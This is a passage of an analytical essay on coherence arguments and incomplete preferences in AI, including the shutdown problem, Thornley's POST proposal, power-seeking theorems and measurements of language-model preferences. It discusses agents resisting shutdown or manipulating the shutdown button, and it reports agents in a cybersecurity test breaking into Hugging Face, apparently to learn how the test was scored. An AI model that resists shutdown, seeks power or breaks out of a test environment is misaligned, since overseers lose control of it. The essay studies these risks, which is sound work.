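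Wentworth still suspected that the small examples were misleading, because the agent in each was indifferent between keeping its preference gaps and filling them. He expected such indifference to be less common with many more trades. Petersen replied that his theorems hold for decision problems of any finite size, so an agent that can assign probabilities to its future offers will never find a commitment it prefers to following his rule. This result removes the agent's reason to fill its gaps without giving it a reason to keep them. Thornley acknowledged that he had not solved the problem of this indifference.

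### What choices can reveal

Suppose an observer repeatedly offers the agent A, A- and B together. It sometimes takes A and sometimes B, but never A-. An agent that weights the two measures equally would do the same, because A and B score 2 and A- scores 1.8. Its ranking is a completion of the first agent's preferences, and the observer can't tell from these choices which of the two agents is choosing. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the statistician Leonard Savage discussed this problem in 1954 and chose to build his theory on the relation "is not preferred to", which avoids separating indifference from a gap in preferences.

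Offering the options in pairs separates the two agents:

| Offer | Scores with equal weights | The completion takes | The agent with gaps takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or B | 2.2 and 2 | A+ | either |
| A- or B | 1.8 and 2 | B | either |
| A or B+ | 2 and 2.2 | B+ | either |

If the agent takes B over A+, it is not following this completion, but it might be following one that gives the second measure more weight. Two choices are enough to rule out every completion. Suppose the agent takes B over A+ on one occasion and A over B+ on another. A complete ranking would have to put B at least as high as A+, A+ above A, A at least as high as B+, and B+ above B, so B would rank above itself.

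But the two occasions have to be separate. In an example from the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both of the things it picks. If it adds up their scores on each measure, the four possible results are:

| First pick | Second pick | Total scores | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (6.2, 2.2) | 4.2 |
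| A | B | (4, 4) | 4.0 |
| B+ | A+ | (4.4, 4.4) | 4.4 |
| B+ | B | (2.2, 6.2) | 4.2 |

An agent that looks ahead will not pick A and then B, because B+ and A+ together are better on both measures. Picking A and then B would have ruled out every completion of its preferences. Each of the other three results is acceptable and is the best one for some way of weighting the measures.

An agent with transitive preferences behaves as if they were complete in any series of choices it knows about in advance. It carries out a plan that is no worse than any alternative, and some complete ranking that keeps all its preferences will put that plan first. An agent with that ranking may not maximize expected utility, as the choice of C over A and B showed. A single run therefore can't prove that the agent has gaps in its preferences. To prove that, an observer would have to restart the agent several times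 or find out what it would have done at other points.

### Trammelling

Petersen coined the word *trammelling* for the worry that an agent following his rule would eventually choose as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. He and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen when the agent knows the whole series of choices. They distinguish what an agent's preferences permit from what it actually does. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences equally permitted it to go to the water.

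In Chang's pump, an agent that gives up A and then takes B over A- is likewise only carrying out one of the plans it was free to choose at the start. If it chooses between A and B repeatedly, picking A once does not commit it to picking A again. Petersen describes this as a conceptual argument and offers formal results only for agents that receive offers they had not imagined.

Suppose such an agent chooses B over A, expecting no further choices, and then discovers that it can swap B for A-. To avoid ending up with something worse than A, it keeps B, even though it has a gap between B and A-. Petersen counts this as trammelling. He proves that it can't happen if the unexpected choices lead only to options the agent already knew it could reach.

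When new options do appear, he can still guarantee that some gaps survive if the options divide into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. A+, A and A- form one such class, and B+, B and B- form another. However many unexpected options appear, the agent remains free to choose between the best members of the classes. This preserves the gap between A+ and B+, but the theorem does not guarantee that any of the other eight gaps between these two classes will survive.

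Many agents' options can't be divided into classes like these. For example, an option that scores (0.5, 0.5) is worse than both A and B, so the agent can compare it with members of both classes. Another of Petersen's results doesn't require classes, but it protects choices between two incomparable options only if no option the agent has preferences about is better than either. If a better option is always conceivable, no option qualifies. Neither result covers chance events. The results show that an agent needn't lose all the gaps in its preferences, but not that it will keep the ones its designers care about.

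### Permitted choices and actual choices

Designers may care about gaps because of the *shutdown problem*, which is to build a useful AI system that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown button. Thornley had proposed giving such a system gaps between outcomes in which somebody presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does. In *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a 2023 post, Wentworth explains why the system's behaviour has to show a gap. Suppose nobody presses the button in A or A+, and somebody does in B. A useful system will spend resources to turn A into A+, but we don't want it to spend anything to move between B and either A or A+. It can't be indifferent between B and each of the others, because it would then be indifferent between A and A+.

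Wentworth therefore objected that it doesn't matter what Petersen's rule permits at the start. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the beginning. If the plan involves the button being pressed, the agent will make sure that it is. Petersen replied that an agent with several acceptable plans doesn't mind which one it follows, so it has no reason to give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another. He added that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to stop the agent from manipulating the button, and that his own rule was never meant to do this alone.

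They also meant different things by "no preference". For Wentworth, an agent with a gap will not give up either option to get the other. For Petersen and Thornley, it may choose either. The difference matters when the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. An agent that never gives up A for B misses A+, so to avoid that loss it has to give up A for B, at least as an intermediate step.

Another commenter on Petersen's post made this point. If B is an outcome in which the button is pressed, the agent might arrange for that to happen because it eventually leads to something better. Petersen answered that the agent is still free to end up with either B or A+. That is true, but the commenter was worried about what the agent would do to get there. An agent can't take every such opportunity and also refuse ever to cross a gap, unless it has preferences about the crossing itself.

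Thornley conceded part of Wentworth's case in a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He wrote that agents with gaps must be resolute to avoid money pumps, and that resolute agents are trammelled in those pumps. In Chang's pump, for example, we can always interpret the agent as indifferent between A and B and preferring both to A-. He did not think this made his proposal unsafe, because trammelling turns gaps into strict preferences but does not reverse strict preferences the agent already has. Resisting shutdown uses resources, so he hopes to train agents that strictly prefer not to resist. The safety of such an agent would depend on that preference as well as on its gaps.

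### When histories count as outcomes

Shah's result about histories seems to contradict Thornley's claim that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected-utility maximizer. An agent with gaps in its preferences still behaves in some way, so Shah's construction applies to it.

The fitted function gives 1 to every history in which the agent makes only choices its rule allows, and 0 to the rest. Taking A- after giving up A scores 0, while taking A- from a fresh choice between A- and B scores 1. Taking B over A+ in one run and A over B+ in another both score 1. These two choices excluded every completion before, but they no longer conflict, because B when the alternative was A+ is now a different outcome from B when the alternative was B+, as with Herb's Fiats.

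Both claims are true because Thornley's outcomes are what the agent ends up with, while Shah's are everything that happened along the way. Saying that an agent is or isn't an expected-utility maximizer therefore means little until we specify what counts as an outcome.

A defender of the coherence argument can't answer Thornley by treating whole histories as outcomes. The agent with gaps would then count as a maximizer, but so would the twitching robot, so we couldn't infer that a maximizer would gather resources or resist shutdown. If outcomes are only what the agent ends up with, the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility excludes some behaviour, but the agent with gaps is a counterexample to it. The defender then needs a separate reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences over those outcomes.

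The critics face a similar constraint. One commenter on Petersen's post argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the same behaviour, we might as well build that agent. Such an agent always exists when outcomes are histories, and it would treat the shutdown button the same way as the original agent. Gaps in preferences can still be useful to a designer, because training a system to have no preference between two results may be easier than giving it the right preferences over every history that leads to them.

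## Does training push AI systems towards complete preferences over outcomes?

No theorem shows that a capable agent must fill its preferential gaps, but training might still remove them. This version of the coherence argument relies on how developers select systems. They keep the ones that do well on tasks, and a system that wastes resources will tend to do worse.

### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted Shah's point that every behaviour maximizes some utility function. She argued that coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others, even though it rules none out completely.

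Her reason is that an agent's preferences and beliefs can conflict even if its behaviour fits some utility function. She compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim, and neither will give way. For now the two couples behave identically, but the second will probably settle their dispute and drive off.

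In another example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets less than the $5 membership offered. This gives the assistant a reason to change if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but not if it simply likes agreeing to things.

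Grace describes three ways such a conflict could lead to change. The agent could reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process could make it more coherent, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. She works through only the first in detail and expects the others to be similar.

She also thinks reform usually makes agents more goal-directed, because it tends to leave them much as they were but less wasteful. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake.

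Grace calls this creature indifferent, but it behaves as if it had a preferential gap, since a slightly better price doesn't settle whether it buys. It could give fifteen blue balls for a red one, then sell the red one for ten and lose five. It could prevent this loss by valuing red balls at exactly twelve blue ones, or by following Thornley's policy of never choosing something worse than an option already turned down. Under that policy, having given up fifteen blue balls, the creature would refuse to sell for ten, and it could keep its whole range of acceptable prices. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that a creature might adopt an easy fix for the particular pump it faces, which would relieve the pressure to become coherent. So the losses give the creature a reason to change something, but not necessarily its preferences.

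Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People still violate independence after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she notes that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution far longer. In a summary published two weeks later, AI Impacts claims only "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, for systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed.

### Having goals in the first place

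In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah resolved much of their disagreement by distinguishing systems that have goals weakly from systems that have them strongly. Shah agreed that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones, but he objected to the step from being intelligent to having goals at all. He thought it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and he doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. On balance he still expected advanced AI to care about things, but he did not think mathematics could establish this.

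Ngo thought the argument lacked an account of what it means for a real system to have preferences, apart from how it behaves. Grace had suggested in a footnote that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. People could prove theorems about health points, and the idea might help doctors decide which patients to treat first, but it wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver because it leaves out how a liver works. He worried that utility functions hide our ignorance about goals in the same way.

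Ngo's objection makes the first of Grace's three routes hard to test, because nobody can yet inspect a system and tell which of its preferences conflict. The route through designers avoids much of this problem, because the designers' own preferences supply a standard. In another of Grace's examples, an AI consistently pays more for red balls on Tuesdays. It has nothing to repair by its own standards, but an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball will object when the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner then has a reason to retrain the AI, but only towards preferences like the owner's, which may also be incomplete.

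### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the prediction more systematically for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems roughly as capable as people at cognitive work. He divides the argument into three premises, rejects all of them, and asks what weaker claims might replace them.

The first premise is that someone could exploit any agent that violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Bales finds no argument that violating continuity, one of the four, makes an agent exploitable. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, however small. These payments aren't a guaranteed loss, even if they look foolish. A system designed to promote wellbeing might behave this way because it assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely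 many people. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere.

Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness works when we aim to model behaviour, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. He defines preferences as dispositions to choose, which changes how we describe the agent that scores options on two measures. That agent might choose either option when offered A+ and B, or A and B, but it always chooses A+ over A. We could call it indifferent between the options in each of the first two pairs, in which case it would violate transitivity instead of completeness. But its choices would be the same under either description, and it could still avoid losses by remembering which options it had turned down.

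The second premise is that AGI will not be exploitable. The argument for it is that developers will work hard to make systems competent, the most capable systems will survive, and AI will help to improve AI. Bales replies that some institutions under strong competitive pressure remain exploitable. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. If three directors rank three plans X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, one majority prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because such cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

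He then argues that satisfying the axioms would probably leave an AGI worse off overall. The axioms protect it only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them, and has the right goods to trade. Even then, that person could turn to lies or threats, which work just as well on an expected-utility maximizer. The AGI could instead put the effort of satisfying the axioms into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximizing expected utility also becomes computationally intractable when a system describes the world in enough detail.

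An AGI with circular preferences may also have a reason not to remove the cycle when it builds its own successor, which counts against Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will repair their vulnerabilities. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could break the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. But that successor would pay to swap C for A, which the AGI considers a change for the worse.

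Bales would replace the second premise with the claim that training will make AGI behave more like an expected-utility maximizer than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This claim fits the limits of training, since developers can only reward a system for how it behaves in the situations they test.

The third premise is that knowing an AGI maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does. Bales rejects this for the same reason as Shah. To make useful predictions, we would need to know something about the AGI's utility function, perhaps by studying current training methods or by showing that capable systems tend to have simple utility functions. We would also need to know that its beliefs are reasonable. He suggests that what we learn about the system's goals may be more useful than the formal model.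 For example, we can predict that Omohundro's chess machine will gather resources mainly because its goal sets no limit on the number of games.

### Yudkowsky's appeal to reinforcement learning

In the second half of 2026, Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the 2018 essay that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the score depends on later outcomes, Yudkowsky wrote, a system that goes round in circles will score badly. Training would therefore eliminate circular trades and any preference over histories that made them worthwhile. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank what they want.

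Yudkowsky cited as evidence an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been "too incoherent to hack out of the box".

Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts: that outcomes matter to the agent, and that a highly capable agent of this kind will gather resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that the first part needs its own argument. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's claim about training can fill this gap and said that it describes what developers already do. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new stage of training that year. In this method, a program checks the answers to tasks such as maths and coding puzzles,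 and the system learns from the results.

A third participant objected that the term "coherence arguments" had always covered a wide range of arguments, including ones like Yudkowsky's. The second commenter thought it had covered only the claim that agents good at achieving outcomes will act like utility maximizers, not the prediction that developers will build such agents.

They also argued about a classroom stock market in which pupils play with pretend money and don't care how much they end up with, only that prices match their favourite funny numbers. The second commenter said the market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. The reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to whoever traded coherently. This is Grace's competitive route. It works in the classroom if at least one pupil wants the money, but it applies to AI systems only if those that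 waste resources lose influence.

Yudkowsky's argument is a reasonable case for expecting AI systems to care about results. Capable agents have to keep working towards something over many steps, and the Hugging Face agents did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns cycles, and an agent with preferential gaps can avoid them by remembering which options it gave up. The break-in is no evidence either way about whether the Hugging Face agents could rank every pair of outcomes.

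### Measurements on language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two described states they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and recorded how often each model chose each description.

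The largest models' choices formed cycles in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, and fitted utility functions predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

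The researchers also trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In large models, these probes did nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This partly answers Ngo's demand for something beyond behaviour. But the probes learned from the same forced choices, so they can't reveal a gap that doesn't show up in those choices.

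These models chose between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving the parrot, so they had nothing at stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The tasks included answering questions from the website Quora, doing professional work from 44 occupations, and completing shorter or longer versions of the same exercise. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

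Several of these models also tended to pick an option because it came first or second. The researchers removed this effect from their estimates of preference strength, but it could also produce cycles. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing between tasks at random, and its choices will form cycles in a quarter of triples. Some of the apparent gain in coherence could therefore come from weaker position bias. Wang and colleagues also mention a concurrent study by Yamin and others, which found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

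Their results complicate Yudkowsky's claim about what training removes. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model's favourite questions were those whose ideal answers resembled what models write when free to write anything. These are preferences about what a model spends its time doing, and Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards models for doing tedious work. The preferences may have survived because they rarely reduced a model's reward, since models usually can't choose their tasks during training.

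*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the guaranteed alternative.

But prompts could change this. When the researchers told the model to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to act angry, it gambled more, even at unfavourable odds. If the angry model paid a trader $11 for a 10% chance of $100, and the frightened model then sold that chance back for $5, a trader who controlled the prompts would make $6. The model may have coherent preferences in both moods if the prompt is part of the outcome, but it has no single ranking if only the money counts.

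### Decisiveness and completeness

None of this shows that the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent may have preferential gaps, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report one. Their proxy for completeness is how consistently a model picks the same outcome when they repeat the question or swap the order, which they treat as its confidence. An indifferent model scores badly, although indifference satisfies the completeness axiom. A model with gaps scores perfectly if it always settles them by the first of the two measures it uses to compare outcomes.

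Tak and colleagues describe a coherent preference as a stable ordering that doesn't depend on how someone frames or asks the question. This is also a standard of consistency, and an agent with gaps in its preferences could meet it by settling those gaps the same way each time.

The low rate of cycles implies that the largest models either have few preference gaps or settle them consistently. Suppose a model always picks A over A-, but has a gap between B and each of them and chooses at random, with equal odds, whenever it faces a gap. It picks A- over B half the time and B over A half the time, so it forms a cycle in a quarter of its attempts at this triple. If cycles occur in fewer than 1% of triples overall, then fewer than 4% of triples can be like this one.

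A good fit to a utility function is weaker evidence than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose A+, A and A- have means of 1, 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.2, while B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The next table compares this model's predictions with the choices of the coin-tossing agent.

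| Choice | Agent with gaps | Utility model |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100% | over 99.9% |
| A over A- | 100% | over 99.9% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 52% |
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| A- over B | 50% | 48% |

The utility model fits almost perfectly, even though the agent has a gap between B and each of the others. The model represents the gap as great uncertainty about the value of B.

Adding B+ and B- would expose the difference. The agent would choose firmly among the three versions of A and among the three versions of B, but split evenly between any A and any B. The model would have to give the A options a much larger standard deviation than the B options to fit both the even split and the firm choices among the B options. It would need the reverse to fit the firm choices among the A options, so it could not fit all of the agent's choices. A good test for gaps should therefore include slightly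 better and worse versions of both options.

The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* and *AI Revealed Preferences* don't include such a test. Mazeika and colleagues come closest when they compare different amounts of different goods, such as lives saved in various countries. They report, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If GPT-4o has a gap here, it should be willing to choose either side over a range of amounts, like Grace's creature with its red balls. But the researchers fitted a smooth curve for each good and calculated a single exchange rate, which would hide such a range. Wang and colleagues compared questions only across categories, so their main comparisons never pair a question with a slightly worse version of itself. Since they found that models prefer well-written questions, they could run the test by finding a pair in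 which a model chooses each question about equally often, then rewording both.

### What the training signal ranks

Forced choice also matters in training. Developers commonly show people two answers and ask which is better. They then fit a *reward model* that gives every answer a single score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. These people may have preferential gaps, but the data can't record those gaps if they have to pick one answer.

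The scores can then fill gaps in people's preferences. Suppose 90% of people choose A over A-, but split evenly between A and B and between A- and B. The Bradley–Terry model, a common kind of reward model, gives each answer a score r and predicts that people will choose x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for A-.

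| Choice | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A over A- | 90% | 76% |
| A over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A- | 50% | 64% |

The people had no overall preference between A and B, or between B and A-, but the reward model ranks A above B and B above A-. A language model trained on these scores will learn to choose accordingly, at least in situations like those in training. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating the reward model's scores as the language model's own values, so this training may not give it a complete ranking of all the outcomes it could bring about. Still, the way developers collect and score comparisons pushes the model towards completeness, and would do so even if nobody could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences.

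Automatically checked rewards push less towards complete preferences. If a program earns 1 point for passing every test and 0 otherwise, training teaches the system to prefer programs that pass. One passing program may be faster and another easier to read, but both score 1, so the reward doesn't teach the system to trade speed against readability at any particular rate.

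## How much goal-directedness follows from the weaker axioms?

If training leaves some capable AI systems with preferential gaps, we can't describe those systems with a single utility function. But an agent with gaps can still pursue goals, so a weaker version of the coherence argument might hold. How much weaker depends on what "goal-directed" means and which axioms the agent satisfies.

### Three ways to define it

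Shah used the term informally, for the kind of behaviour that worries people about AI, such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made the judgment a matter of probability. They describe a system either as a *device*, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, by a function that it optimizes. Bayes' rule then compares the two descriptions using only the system's behaviour:

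P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

Simpler utility functions start with a higher probability. A very short rule predicts the twitching robot perfectly, so its twitching gives us no reason to call it an agent. This is close to Fernandez's shortest-program test.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well we can predict a system by assuming that it optimizes a utility function U. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π, it is

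MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of actions available at each. Each m is a model of how an agent with utility function U might act. There is one model for every level of expected utility the agent could reach, and it is as random as possible while reaching that level. Here m(D) is the probability that m assigns to the action taken at D. MEG is therefore the amount by which the best of these models outperforms random guessing at predicting the system's actions.

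In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that action a probability of 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that runs at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.)

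Shah's construction also applies here if U can depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose what U depends on, such as the cheese. They add that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

### Does the measure assume complete preferences?

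MEG compares behaviour with a single utility function. When researchers don't know the function, they search a class of them, but the score still comes from the one function that fits best. Agents with gaps therefore get low scores. Suppose the agent that rates options on two measures receives one of four equally likely offers and tosses a coin whenever it has a gap.

| Offer | Agent with gaps | Best single-function model |
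|---|---|---|
| A or A- | always A | A, 75% |
| B or B- | always B | B, 75% |
| A or B- | either, 50% each | A, 75% |
| A- or B | either, 50% each | B, 75% |

The agent scores 0.13, less than the mouse that runs the wrong way one time in five, although it never takes an option when it prefers the other. No utility function over the four outcomes gives a higher score. MEG counts random choice across a gap as a mistake. If the agent settled its gaps by the first measure instead of tossing a coin, it would score 0.69. As it is, it scores 0.69 on the first two offers alone and 0 on the last two. To judge such an agent fairly, we would have to look separately at the choices on which all its utility functions agree.

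*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. Even if that is right, we can still ask whether an agent will gather resources or resist shutdown.

### What each set of assumptions yields

The next table starts with the least informative assumptions. "Fixed outcomes" means that the theory specifies in advance which differences between outcomes count, and excludes differences in how the agent reached them.

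| Assumptions | What follows | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| All four axioms, with whole histories as outcomes | Nothing about behaviour | Any policy is optimal for a function that gives 1 to the histories it can produce and 0 to all others. |
| Fixed outcomes, no cycles of strict preference | Any finite set contains an option to which the agent prefers no other | If the agent preferred some other option to each one, moving from option to preferred option would eventually complete a cycle. |
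| Fixed outcomes, all the axioms except completeness | The agent prefers whatever all the functions in a set favour, and has no settled preference where they conflict | By the multi-utility theorem, it prefers X to Y exactly when every function rates X at least as high and some function rates it higher. |
| Fixed outcomes, all four axioms | The agent maximizes one utility function, which could be any function | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies the function, and any assignment of numbers to outcomes satisfies the axioms. |

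Completeness adds less than the coherence argument implies. It settles the choices that the other axioms leave open, but it doesn't determine what the agent wants. To predict that an agent will gather resources, we need a premise about what it wants, whether it has one utility function or many.

### Resources that every function favours

Suppose the two-measure agent can choose A (3, 1) or B (1, 3) immediately, or first pick up a tool that adds 0.2 to both scores of either option. With the tool, its options are A+ (3.2, 1.2) and B+ (1.2, 3.2). It prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so if it compares whole plans, it will reject both plans without the tool. We can therefore predict that it will pick up the tool, but not whether it will then choose A+ or B+.

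The same argument works for any resource that makes every plan better according to every utility function in the set. An agent doesn't need a complete ranking to want more energy or computing power, as long as getting more doesn't require giving up anything that adds utility under any of its functions.

Acquiring most resources means giving something up. Suppose the tool adds 0.2 to the first score but takes 0.1 from the second, turning A into (3.2, 0.9), and the agent has a gap between this option and A. An agent that adds its scores would pick up the tool, because 4.1 is more than 4, but the two-measure agent may leave it. The more an agent's functions disagree about whether a resource is worth what it gives up, the less we can say about whether it will seek that resource.

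Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point without using gaps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict that an AI system would disempower humanity to gain power, we would have to show that it cares very little about anything this would damage.

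Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximize expected utility and proves several results about power-seeking. He calls the assumption substantive, and in a footnote he says he is sceptical of the argument that optimization, by penalizing sure losses, will eliminate every other kind of agent. His theorems therefore describe what maximizers would do, but they don't show that advanced AI systems will be maximizers.

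Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about. He represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no function ruled out, and almost no chance of indifference between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger range. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller range and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is better and still lies within the larger range.

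The second result doesn't need completeness. It needs only the other axioms and a single strict preference between two outcomes, say A+ over A. For any lottery in the smaller range, the larger range contains a version with a slightly higher chance of A+ and a slightly lower chance of A. None of the agent's utility functions rates the new lottery lower and at least one rates it higher, so the agent prefers it. Every plan that takes the smaller range is therefore worse than some plan that takes the larger one.

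The first result does depend on completeness. Suppose an agent chooses between a position that offers only A and one that offers A or B. If A and B never tie, a random maximizer takes the second position three times in four. Half the time it prefers B and takes the second position. Otherwise it prefers A, which both positions offer, so it picks either one with equal probability. The two-measure agent may take either position, and nothing in its preferences makes the one with more options more likely.

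Tarsney thinks these results may have limited predictive use. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither position has the larger range in his sense. He also proves that no goal of this kind can rank every pair of options. He expects the results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

Shutdown is a worrying case because an agent that stays on could usually get the same results as one that has been switched off, simply by doing nothing, and it has other options too. If staying on would raise both scores, the two-measure agent has as much reason to resist shutdown as a maximizer does. Gaps in an agent's preferences help only if they leave it with no preference between staying on and being shut down.

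### Gaps between histories of different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent has many preferences between histories in which shutdown comes at the same time, and none between histories in which it comes at different times. Thornley counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it reliably chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

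Thornley argues that a POST-agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Resisting might give a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both options leave some chance of each possible trajectory length. He calls such options *same-length lotteries*. The agent can have preferences between them, and Thornley derives those preferences in three steps.

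1. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. This follows from POST and three further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy. One of them is Lederman's principle of negative dominance.
2. If the agent has no preference between several results, it won't pay to make some of them more likely. Thornley imagines an ice-cream shop that picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel.
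3. We can split any lottery by the time of shutdown. The agent has no preference between the resulting parts, by step 1, so by step 2 it won't pay to shift probability between them.

Thornley calls the result *Neutrality*. If X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y for every shutdown time and better for at least one, the agent reliably chooses X. Resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for what it values. So in almost every situation, some way of allowing shutdown is better than resisting, no matter when shutdown comes.

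Incomplete preferences don't imply Neutrality, because step 2 goes beyond the weaker axioms. The two-measure agent violates it. An even chance of A or B averages (2, 2). Giving up 0.1 on both measures to raise the chance of A to 90% changes the average to (2.7, 1.1). The agent has a gap between these two lotteries, so it might make this trade. Thornley expects training to prevent such trades. For example, a robot that fetches coffee would lose reward if it spent its user's money bribing a barista to hand it one of two identical cups.

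### Neutrality+

Neutrality says nothing when one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. To cover these cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length, so that each length i has its own utility function uᵢ. Designers fix the exchange rate between lengths by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries. Two more conditions are transitivity and a weak form of independence that covers only indifference. Together with Neutrality, these assumptions imply *Neutrality+*: for same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

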